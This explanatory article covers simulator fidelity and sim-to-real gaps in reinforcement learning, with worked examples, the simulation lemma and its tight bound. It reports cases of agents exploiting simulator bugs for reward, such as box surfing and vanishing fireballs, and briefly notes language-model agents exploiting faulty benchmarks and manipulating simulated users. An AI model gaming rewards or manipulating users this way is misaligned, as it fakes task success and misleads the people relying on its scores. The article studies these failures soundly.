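# Simulator Fidelity and Sim-to-Real Gaps When Simulators Supply the Reward

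## What does it mean for a simulator to supply the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, which is a number scoring how well it did, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The agent may be a robot's control program or a language model that books flights. Developers often train or test it in a simulator, a program or model that stands in for the real environment and returns the results of the agent's actions. A physics engine can stand in for a robot and its workbench, a working copy of a shopping site for the site itself, and a language model for a customer or a patient. The reward then comes from the simulator too, so it measures how well the agent does there. How well it reflects performance in the real environment depends on the simulator's fidelity, meaning how closely the simulator matches reality in the respects that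 affect the reward.

### A cup and a shelf

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup and stand it on a shelf. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the angle and speed of each joint and the cup's position, weight and slipperiness. Perhaps twenty times a second, the control program sends the motors a command, called an *action*, and the state changes. The program rarely has access to the whole state. Instead, it receives an *observation*, which here consists of a camera image and some joint readings. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is now often a neural network.

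The *reward* is the number that training pushes up, or by which a tester grades the agent. Here it could be 1 at the step when the cup comes to stand on the shelf, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts; ten seconds at twenty commands a second makes 200. Designers often add a *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for only γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.99, a cup that reaches the shelf after 100 steps earns about 0.37 and one that takes 200 steps about 0.13, so the quicker arm scores higher. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect from a given starting point:

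V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], summed up to the horizon,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. With no discounting (γ = 1) and a single reward of 1 for success, the value is simply the probability of success. That is why a plain success rate can serve as the score in most of what follows.

### Three jobs, often in one program

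A simulator can do up to three jobs: compute the next state, produce what the agent sees, and score the result. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, one version of which has a separate function for each job. In the version most people use, a single function called "step" takes the agent's action and returns a new observation and a reward together. This is convenient, but when the reward is misleading, someone who looks only at the reward cannot tell which job went wrong.

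When a robot is trained in simulation to put a cup on a shelf, the simulator computes whether the fingers hold the cup or let it slip, renders the camera image, and compares the cup's coordinates with the shelf's to determine the reward. If the simulated friction is too high, a poor grip can succeed. If the images lack glare and blur, the policy doesn't train on conditions it will meet in a kitchen. A poorly designed success check might also reward the robot for leaving the cup on its side.

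An agent's score can depend heavily on what information it is given. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), which introduces a common interface for software-agent environments, describes Calendar Gym, a scheduling test built by the company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named each calendar's exact identifier, and about 40% when the same task described the calendars in ordinary language. A high score in an environment that supplies identifiers may therefore not carry over to an office where people say "the team calendar".

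A simulator's jobs can be split among separate programs, as in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents. Python code updates a shop's or an airline's database whenever the agent calls a tool. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. A fixed rule then gives a reward of 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise.

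### An exact check of an inexact world

That last rule doesn't depend on opinion. In one of the retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. A computer can check this kind of reward exactly, which can make it look like ground truth.

The rule's comparison is exact, but the database it checks is simulated. Yao and colleagues also warn that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent can break the shop's policy by returning the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm, and the database ends up the same as if it had asked. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) makes the broader point that a single check on the end state does not measure how efficiently the agent worked or how well it dealt with the customer.

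Exactness also limited the tasks. A database can have a single correct ending only if the customer's wishes lead to a single outcome, so Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instruction to allow only one, ran trials, and rewrote it until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They also made the databases and rules simpler than their real counterparts. Real customers can be ambiguous about what they want, so a perfect score shows that the agent can serve customers with clear wishes when the records and rules are simple.

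When a simulated robot arm is rewarded for putting a cup on a shelf, the physics engine stores the cup's coordinates to many decimal places, so whether the cup is on the shelf has a definite answer. That answer is still correct if the engine gives rubber fingertips more grip than real rubber has, even though no real arm could have lifted the cup that way. The result also depends on when the simulator checks. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing game that stops for good at the finish line, where a car about to crash just beyond the line loses nothing because the crash never happens. Similarly, a cup that would topple a second after the attempt ends still counts as on the shelf.

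### What developers simulate, and why

Simulators that supply rewards fall into three broad families: physics engines, replica software and simulated people. Physics engines such as MuJoCo, Bullet and PhysX compute how bodies move and touch. Wong, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, distinguish the engine from the simulation platform around it, which adds the rendering, sensors, robot models and tasks. Replica software imitates a program or website well enough for an agent to work in it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, list clones of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. Simulated people are language models that play the person an agent talks to. Their use is already disputed, and the full title of *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls them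 unreliable proxies for human users. Some simulators combine families, such as τ-bench, which has a simulated customer and a replica shop.

Developers use all of these simulators for both evaluation and training. In evaluation, the policy stays fixed and a person uses the score for decisions such as which of two products is better or whether one is ready. In training, the score is used to update the policy repeatedly. Training seems to be a much larger market for replica software than evaluation. An employee of one startup that builds these environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

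Real robots are slow and expensive, and an untrained policy can break the robot or hurt someone. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulated robots can run faster than real time, thousands at once on graphics processors, and that a simulated experiment can be repeated from exactly the same starting conditions, which a physical one cannot. Studies that use both can therefore run many more trials in simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot policies in three simulators and on real hardware, and reports 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones.

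The reasons are similar for software agents. A mistaken refund in a replica shop costs nobody anything, and some real sites block agents (Amazon blocks most of them, according to Barber and Denain). Fidelity is expensive here too. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a typical website replica and around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many rough environments and a few accurate ones.

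### The gap

Wong and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = score of π in simulation − score of π in reality,

for any score where higher is better. If the arm shelves the cup in 85% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. A positive gap means disappointment on deployment; a negative one means that the simulator was harsher than the world. Aljalbout and colleagues use the absolute value instead, which loses this distinction.

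They also insist on distinguishing differences between two environments from differences in a policy's scores. If a simulated kitchen has the wrong wallpaper, a policy whose actions don't depend on wallpaper will still score the same there as in the real kitchen. They think an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor required. The gap therefore depends on the policy as well as the simulator, so nobody can certify a simulator as "accurate to within five points" without saying for which policies.

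Any measured gap is also an estimate. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a study of robot policies in reconstructed scenes, ran 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. If an arm succeeds in 10 of 20 real trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 30% to 70%, so a measured gap of 15 points could be due to chance.

### Right on average, right in order, right under pressure

People who ask whether a simulator is accurate may be asking whether its scores are right on average, whether it ranks policies correctly, or whether either remains true once someone optimises a policy against it. The answers can differ. Suppose four policies for the cup have the following invented success rates.

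**Simulator One: wrong average, right ranking**

| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| B | 50 | 78 | +28 |
| C | 40 | 64 | +24 |
| D | 30 | 52 | +22 |
| Average | 45 | 71 | +26 |

**Simulator Two: right average, wrong ranking**

| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | −25 |
| B | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| C | 40 | 42 | +2 |
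| D | 30 | 58 | +28 |
| Average | 45 | 45 | 0 |

Simulator One inflates every score, so a developer who trusted its scores would expect 90% success from policy A and get 60%. The developer could still use it to pick the best of the four policies. Simulator Two has an average gap of zero, but it would lead the developer to pick policy D, the worst of the four, whose real success rate is 30 points below the best policy's. Averaging the sizes of the errors and ignoring their signs doesn't help either. The average is 26 points for Simulator One and 15 for Simulator Two, so the simulator with the smaller errors still leads to the wrong choice.

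A line of algebra shows why. For two policies π and μ,

simulated lead of π over μ = real lead of π over μ + G(π) − G(μ).

Only the difference between the two policies' gaps affects how they compare. Policy A's real lead over D is 30 points. In Simulator Two the gaps are −25 and +28, so the lead becomes 30 − 25 − 28 = −23 and the order reverses. In Simulator One the lead becomes 30 + 30 − 22 = 38, and the order is preserved. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) bases its analysis on this cancellation. If a model underestimates every policy by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, however large that amount is. The tables show that unequal gaps also preserve the order if they differ by less than the policies' real scores do, so closely matched policies are the easiest to misrank.

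Researchers therefore report several measures. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses absolute error, rank correlation, which compares only the orderings, and regret, which is the real score lost by choosing based on the estimates. It notes that zero absolute error would imply a perfect ranking, but the tables show that a perfect ranking does not imply zero error. Studies on robots usually report an ordinary correlation between simulated and real scores, which falls between absolute error and rank correlation. *SimFoundry* (2026) points out that this correlation does not directly measure whether the ranking is preserved.

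The right measure depends on the decision. The ranking is enough for choosing between two policies, and *YUBI-Real2Sim* explicitly does not claim to match success rates. If both policies do worse in simulation, the ranking fails only if their order changes or they tie. But the ranking doesn't help with deciding whether an arm is reliable enough to use, because even the best of four policies may drop two cups in five.

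Both tables describe existing policies, whereas optimisation produces new ones by following the simulated score. Picking the highest of many scores already favours policies whose scores are too high by luck. Training goes further because it can change a policy to exploit the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies". Suppose that more training in Simulator One raises policy A's simulated score from 90 to 96 while its real score drops from 60 to 25. Policy A still ranks first in the simulator but now ranks last in reality, even though the simulator has not changed.

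Ariq and Ahmad tried this on two simulated walking and running tasks. A physics engine stood in for reality, which made true scores easy to obtain, and the simulator was a neural network trained on recordings of that engine. Across 45 policies per task, all trained in the physics engine, the learned model ranked the policies well, putting roughly 2% of pairs in the wrong order on one task and 10% on the other. They then froze the model and trained ten policies per task against it for 500 more steps. One policy's score in the physics engine fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its score in the model went from 371.6 to 372.9, so the gap between the two scores grew from about 43 to about 223.

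That is the most extreme case. On average, real scores fell by 22 and 29 points on the two tasks, while the model's scores fell by 5 and 17. Training had mostly damaged the policies, and the model's scores only partly reflected the damage. This is a different failure from training that raises the simulated score while the real one falls. A developer watching only the model's score would have seen no change in the 328.8 policy.

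## Why do agents find a simulator's mistakes?

Training can raise a policy's simulated score while its real score falls. One cause is *exploitation*, in which the policy scores well by relying on a simulator artifact, a feature of the simulator that has no counterpart in the real environment. This can happen without the agent knowing that it is in a simulator or intending to cheat, because training favours behaviour that scores well, whether the score comes from real skill or from a mistake in the simulator.

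### Picking the best of many

Suppose a developer has 100 policies for putting the cup on the shelf, all with a true value of 0.5. The simulator's scores have independent errors that follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The developer picks the policy with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 0.75. With 10,000 policies, the highest is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the winner scores about 0.89. Its true value is still 0.5, so the larger search raises the winning score by 0.14 without improving the robot's performance.

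Real policies differ in quality. Suppose their true values also vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently of the errors. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, and the best of 100 policies scores about 0.85. The share of its lead over the average policy that is real is, on average,

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 1/2.

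The winner's true value is therefore about 0.68, which is better than a random pick but below the best policy of the hundred, worth about 0.75. Four fifths of the lead would be real if the errors were half as large, and one fifth if they were twice as large.

The bell curve is an optimistic assumption, because a bug can be rare and still cause a very large error. Suppose one policy in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives a perfect score. A random batch of 100 policies has about a 1% chance of including one, a batch of 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a batch of 100,000 almost certainly includes one. A simulator can therefore pass a short test and fail in a long training run. Training also adjusts the policies that scored well, so a policy that gains a little from a bug can lead to others that gain a lot.

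### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of this argument for robots whose exact physical properties are uncertain. Let ξ stand for one version of the simulator, with particular values for such things as mass, friction and delay, drawn from a probability distribution over plausible values. Let J(θ, ξ) be the value of policy θ in that version. A developer can't train on every version, so the developer draws n of them and looks for the policy with the best average score on those. The *simulation optimisation bias* is

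E[ max over θ of (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0.

The first term is the best score on a finite sample of simulators, averaged over all the samples the developer might draw. The second is the best score any single policy can achieve across the whole distribution. The difference can't be negative, because the policy that is best across the distribution could also be chosen for any sample, so the best policy for that sample must score at least as well on it. It often scores better by fitting the sample's peculiarities.

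Suppose half of the simulator's versions have a rough cup and half a slippery one. A light grip scores 0.9 on rough cups and 0.3 on slippery ones, while a firm grip scores 0.6 and 0.8. The firm grip is better overall, averaging 0.7. A developer who trains on one random version sees a best score of 0.9 or 0.8, which averages 0.85. That is 0.15 above the firm grip's overall average, so the bias is 0.15. With two random versions, the best score averages 0.775 and the bias falls to 0.075. Muratore and colleagues prove that the best sample score never rises, on average, as the number of versions grows.

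Nobody can compute the bias directly, since that would require the best policy for the whole distribution. Muratore and colleagues' algorithm, SPOTA, estimates how far a policy falls short and uses the estimate to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on a sample of simulator versions, then trains several reference policies, each starting from the candidate and each on a fresh sample. On every fresh version, it runs the candidate and the reference from the same starting states and records how much better the reference does. If the references do much better, the candidate probably fitted its own sample too closely. SPOTA uses these differences to compute an upper confidence limit on the candidate's average shortfall. Training ends if the limit is below the developer's threshold; otherwise, the procedure repeats with more versions.

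Muratore and colleagues tried this on two real devices, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single version of the simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 real trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Most policies trained on many versions, a method called *domain randomisation*, worked on the real devices without further training. This is better evidence for domain randomisation than for the stopping rule, because a rival method that varies the simulator but has no such rule also succeeded.

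The guarantee also covers only simulators from the same distribution, so it applies to a real device only if the device lies within the range of the simulated versions. Muratore and colleagues concede that nobody can ensure this. All the policies had a larger gap on the pole than on the ball, and they suspect that a worn plastic gear, which the simulator left out, was part of the cause.

### Free energy and other missing laws

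*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary search, which repeatedly copies the best scorers with random changes. This procedure involves no planning, yet it regularly finds simulator bugs.

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, selecting those that swam fastest. A physics simulator advances in small time steps, and the simple Euler method that Sims first used treats speed and force as constant within each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this violates conservation of energy by adding a fraction (ωh)² of the current energy at every step, where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the energy grows by about 0.4% per step at one bounce per second and about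 10% at five. Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and errors of this kind drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Other creatures, selected for jumping, knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air. Sims fixed the physics and did not test the creatures outside the simulation.

Lehman and colleagues report several similar cases.

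| System | What the search produced | What the program got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soft robots | Tiny bodies that vibrated across the floor | Small bodies got long time steps, so they sank into the floor between checks and the correction pushed them out with extra energy |
| Aircraft braking | An enormous force that scored as a gentle stop | Numbers too large to store rolled over to zero |
| Carbon structures | Every atom at the same point | Nothing prevented atoms from overlapping |
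| A robot video game | Robots that wiggled up vertical walls | A bug in the game engine let them climb |

They describe no test of any of these outside the program, and most didn't need one. In the carbon project, physicists corrected their model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

Some surprising behaviour comes from a badly chosen reward rather than a flaw in the simulator. When Sims rewarded speed on land, creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over, as real towers would. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate reward failures from environment failures, though they note that the line can depend on how the designers fix the problem. One of their environment failures comes from the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents were supposed to learn to command small armies. Instead,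 the agents left the area in which they had control, and the game's own, fairly competent program took over and fought for them. Their rewards rose as if they were learning to fight, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they looked at the agents' behaviour.

Dharna and colleagues also show that moving the search into the real world doesn't remove the problem. Two researchers evolved physical circuits that were supposed to generate a steady signal. One design earned a near-perfect score by acting as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, so it relied on a feature of that laboratory. The problem also occurs outside evolutionary search. Virtual robots have slid along walls in a navigation simulator, and agents based on language models have exploited faulty software benchmarks and manipulated simulated users.

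### Surfing on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Over about 110 million games, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. The researchers thought this would be the last stage.

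After 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the hiders' fort. The simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. In reality, a person needs something to push against and can't drag a box along while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort. OpenAI wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies. The seekers began riding boxes 270 million games after the supposed last stage, which shows that a flaw can stay hidden for a long time, even from people who are watching for new behaviour.

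Hiders also exploited the lack of a boundary around the playing area in early versions, running away indefinitely while holding up a wall as a shield. They later learned to push ramps through the outer walls at a particular angle. Baker and colleagues tested the agents on five further tasks, but all five used the same simulated world, so the results don't show how useful the skills would be outside it.

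### Fireballs that never came

Agents can also exploit learned simulators, like the one in Ariq and Ahmad's experiment. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded a random policy making 10,000 attempts at a level of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They used these recordings to train one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a very small policy entirely inside this learned model. The policy's score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counted as solving the level.

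In some attempts during early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the policy moved in a way that made it vanish. Moving has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the policy could find these moves. The model had learned only from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches. The policy also received the model's internal memory, which a player of the real game never sees, and this made it easier to find moves that manipulated the model's predictions.

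They could test the result by running each policy in the original game. They also varied the model's *temperature*, which controls randomness. The model assigns a probability to each of several possible continuations, and the program draws one. At a low temperature it nearly always draws the most likely one, and at a high temperature it draws unlikely ones more often. The table shows the average number of steps survived.

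| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random moves in the real game earn about 210, so the policies with near-perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. The policy that did best in the real game had survived less than half as long in its own model as those policies had in theirs.

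Randomness helped because a trick that makes a fireball vanish depends on the model responding in a particular way. When the model's response to the same move varies, the trick often fails, but keeping out of the fireball's path still works. The real score drops again at 1.30 because too much randomness made the model so difficult that the policy learned less. No one would have chosen 1.15 from the simulated scores alone. Ha and Schmidhuber found it by testing the policies in the real game. Developers can't test so freely when the real environment is a hospital or a busy road.

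### Relying on a mistake or missing a difficulty

Ha and Schmidhuber report a different failure at a temperature of 0.10. The monsters in that model failed to shoot whatever the agent did, because the model never sampled the less likely continuation in which a fireball forms. The policy didn't have to exploit anything, but it never encountered a fireball in training and was unprepared for them in the real game.

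Robots have the same problem with whatever their simulators leave out. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery whose voltage drops under load or with age, so that the motors deliver less force than they did in simulation. A policy can fail on such a robot even if it never encountered a simulator bug. Muratore and colleagues' single-version policies could have failed for either reason, since both can produce a low real-world score.

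A developer can counter exploitation by correcting the faulty rule, making its effects unreliable, or ending training before the policy comes to depend on it. Correcting the rule that let seekers surf, for example, would end the surfing. If the simulator instead leaves something out, such as the effect of weak batteries on a robot, ending training earlier doesn't help. The developer has to add the missing factor to the simulator or train the policy on real experience that includes it.

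Domain randomisation can help with both, but only if it varies the part of the simulator that is wrong. Baker and colleagues varied the rooms, the objects and the number of players from game to game, but the seekers still learned to surf because every version had the same rule for movement. Similarly, a robot trained with a thousand friction values but a battery that never runs down has had no practice with a weak battery.

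## How much performance can a simulator's errors cost?

A simulator's errors can ruin a policy or make no difference to it. The *simulation lemma* limits how far a policy's value in the simulator can be from its value in reality, given the largest error the simulator makes in any single step. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their learning algorithm built its own model of an unfamiliar environment, and they needed to know when the model was good enough to plan with. Later work uses a simpler form, which appears in both *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

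### Reward error and transition error

The lemma compares a real environment with a simulator that has the same states and actions. In each state, each action earns a reward between 0 and 1 and determines the probability of each possible next state. The simulator can be wrong about the rewards, the probabilities or both.

The *reward error*, ε_R, is the largest difference between the simulated and real rewards for any action in any state. The *transition error*, ε_T, is the largest total difference between the simulated and real next-state probabilities for any action in any state. This total is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states.

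Suppose a robot arm has to hold a cup in the air, and the cup slips in 5% of steps in reality but 4% in the simulator. The absolute differences add up to |0.95 − 0.96| + |0.05 − 0.04| = 0.02. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once for the outcome that has too little and once for the outcome that has too much, so an ε_T of 0.02 means that 1% of the probability is in the wrong place. ε_T reaches its maximum of 2 when, for some action, the two environments never lead to the same next state.

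The task has no fixed end, but the discount factor γ keeps the total reward finite. An arm that earned 1 at every step would have a value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The numerical examples below use γ = 0.99, so their values are on a scale from 0 to 100.

### The classical bound

Fix one policy. Let V(s) be its real value starting from state s, and V̂(s) its value in the simulator. The usual form of the lemma is

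|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²), for every state s.

The proof starts from the *Bellman equation*, which splits a policy's value into the reward for the current step and the discounted value of the state it reaches next:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Here R(s) is the policy's average reward in state s, P(s′|s) is the probability that it moves from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Hats mark the simulator's versions. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) along the way, gives

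V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The difference in rewards is at most ε_R by definition. The last sum is a weighted average of the gaps at the next states, so multiplied by γ it is at most γΔ, where Δ is the largest gap at any state.

The sum in the middle takes a small trick. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the differences between them add up to 0, and subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. The values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Subtracting the midpoint, 1/(2(1−γ)), leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1−γ)) in either direction. The middle part, including its factor γ, is therefore at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). Putting the pieces together,

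Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ,

and moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the bound.

An ε_R of 0.01 lowers performance by at most 1 point out of 100, because each step's reward is off by at most 0.01. Transition errors can reduce it much more, since one wrong transition can forfeit everything the policy would have earned afterwards, which is why 1−γ appears squared. With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.02, which corresponds to misplacing 1% of the probability, the bound is 0.99 × 0.02/(2 × 0.01²) = 99. The bound therefore allows a loss of nearly all of a policy's value. With ε_T = 0.002, the bound is 9.9.

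### The tight bound

At ε_T = 0.04, the classical bound is 198, although two values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to how the proof adds up errors. At this ε_T, it allows the simulator to misplace another 2% of the probability at every step. Even at 1% per step, the total reaches 200% after 200 steps, which is impossible because probability already in the wrong place can't be misplaced again.

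They therefore track what the two environments still have in common. The *overlap* of two probability distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For the slipping cup it is 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.99, and after one step it is always at least 1 − ε_T/2. If the same policy runs in both environments from the same starting state, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the remaining overlap survives each step, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. With ε_T = 0.02, this lower bound is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200, and it keeps shrinking towards zero without becoming negative.

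The value bound follows from the overlap. Suppose the real value is the higher one (the argument also works the other way round), and let m be the overlap at step t. Within the overlap, the rewards differ by at most ε_R. Outside it, the worst case is a real reward of 1 and a simulated reward of 0. The expected rewards at that step therefore differ by at most

mε_R + (1 − m) = 1 − (1 − ε_R)m.

Substituting the smallest possible m, multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all steps gives

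|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

The table compares the two bounds when ε_R = 0 and the maximum value is 100.

| ε_T | Probability in the wrong place | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

Lobel and Parr show that keeping only the terms proportional to the errors reduces their bound to the classical one, so the two bounds nearly agree when the errors are small.

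No formula that uses only γ, ε_R and ε_T can improve on the tight bound, because a pair of two-state environments reaches it. Suppose the arm earns 1 for every step in which it holds the cup and 0 once the cup has fallen, and nobody picks the cup up again. In reality the arm never drops it, so the policy is worth 100. In the simulator the cup slips with probability ε_T/2 at each step. With ε_T = 0.02 that is 1%, and the policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. The difference is the 49.7 in the table. (If ε_R is above zero, the simulator also pays only 1 − ε_R for holding the cup.)

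The loss is so large because a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the value as a 1% chance of the task ending at each step. The slipping cup adds another 1% chance, so the rewards last about half as long. Swapping the two environments gives the case developers worry about, where the cup never slips in the simulator but the real arm drops it.

The formula for success rates is slightly different because the arm's total reward is at most 1 per attempt. By the same overlap argument, the gap in success rates after H steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H. For the 200-step task of putting a cup on a shelf, an ε_T of 0.002 allows a gap of up to 18 percentage points.

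### Twice the error for a trained policy

So far the policy was fixed in advance. A developer who trains in the simulator worries instead about how much worse the policy that is best in the simulator might be than the truly best one.

Let B be the bound for a fixed policy, π* the truly best policy and π̂ the best one in the simulator. The simulator can underrate π* by at most B and overrate π̂ by at most B, and π̂ scores at least as well as π* in the simulator. So

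V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + B ≤ V̂(π̂) + B ≤ V(π̂) + 2B,

and training in the simulator costs at most 2B. With ε_T = 0.002, the tight bound doubles from 9.0 to 18.0 and the classical one from 9.9 to 19.8. With ε_T = 0.02, the tight bound doubles to 99.5, which leaves almost no guarantee at all.

A loss that large is possible in theory. Suppose the arm can either grip the cup or press it against a wall. As before, a gripped cup stays up for good in reality but slips in 1% of steps in the simulator. Pressing earns only 0.01 per step, and in 1% of steps the cup jumps loose. In the simulator, it then always lands on a ledge and earns 1 at every later step, but in reality it always falls and breaks.

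| Policy | Value in the simulator | Value in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | 50.25 | 100 |
| Press | 50.25 | 0.5 |

The simulator's rewards are all correct, and its ε_T is only 0.02. The two policies tie in simulation, so training could choose either one, and choosing pressing loses 99.5 points.

The factor of two also determines how large a lead guarantees that the best option is chosen. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that write many machine-learning programs and must decide which to run. A language model can save time by predicting how each program would perform. If every predicted score is within ε of the true score, the program with the highest prediction truly scores at most 2ε below the best one. If the best program truly leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, it will also have the highest prediction. In the cup example with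 ε_T = 0.002, a policy whose real value is more than 18 points above every other policy's will also rank first in the simulator.

### An error that is hard to measure

To use any of these formulas, a developer needs the largest error over every state and action, which Luo and colleagues say is hard to achieve or even assess in practice. Kearns and Singh calculated how many times their learner should try each action in a state to get accurate enough estimates. That number grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by 16. It is an upper bound on the trials needed, so fewer may well be enough. But a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and nobody can test them one by one.

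Systems in use also produce data only about the actions they take. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that uses a demand simulator to set its stores' orders. If a store sells out, the retailer doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too. The simulator could therefore be badly wrong about larger orders without the sales records ever showing it.

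Another problem with using ε_T for physics engines is that it ignores how far apart two states are. Suppose the engine always puts the cup a hundredth of a millimetre from where the real cup comes to rest. These are different states, so their overlap is zero and ε_T is 2, the same as if the simulated cup had landed in another room. The tight bound is then 99 out of 100. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, suggest that measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the probability would have to move, often suit continuous states better.

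The formulas also require rewards with a known maximum. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, point to a standard control problem in which the cost grows with the square of the distance from a target. This cost has no upper limit, so the usual worst-case bounds are infinite. Their own bounds allow larger errors in states with larger costs and remain finite.

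### Features missing from the state

The lemma assumes that the state determines the probabilities of what happens next. Kearns and Singh name a related assumption, that the agent can observe the state, as one of two important caveats to their results. If the simulator's description of the state omits something that matters, a comparison based on that description can make ε_T look like zero even when the values are far apart.

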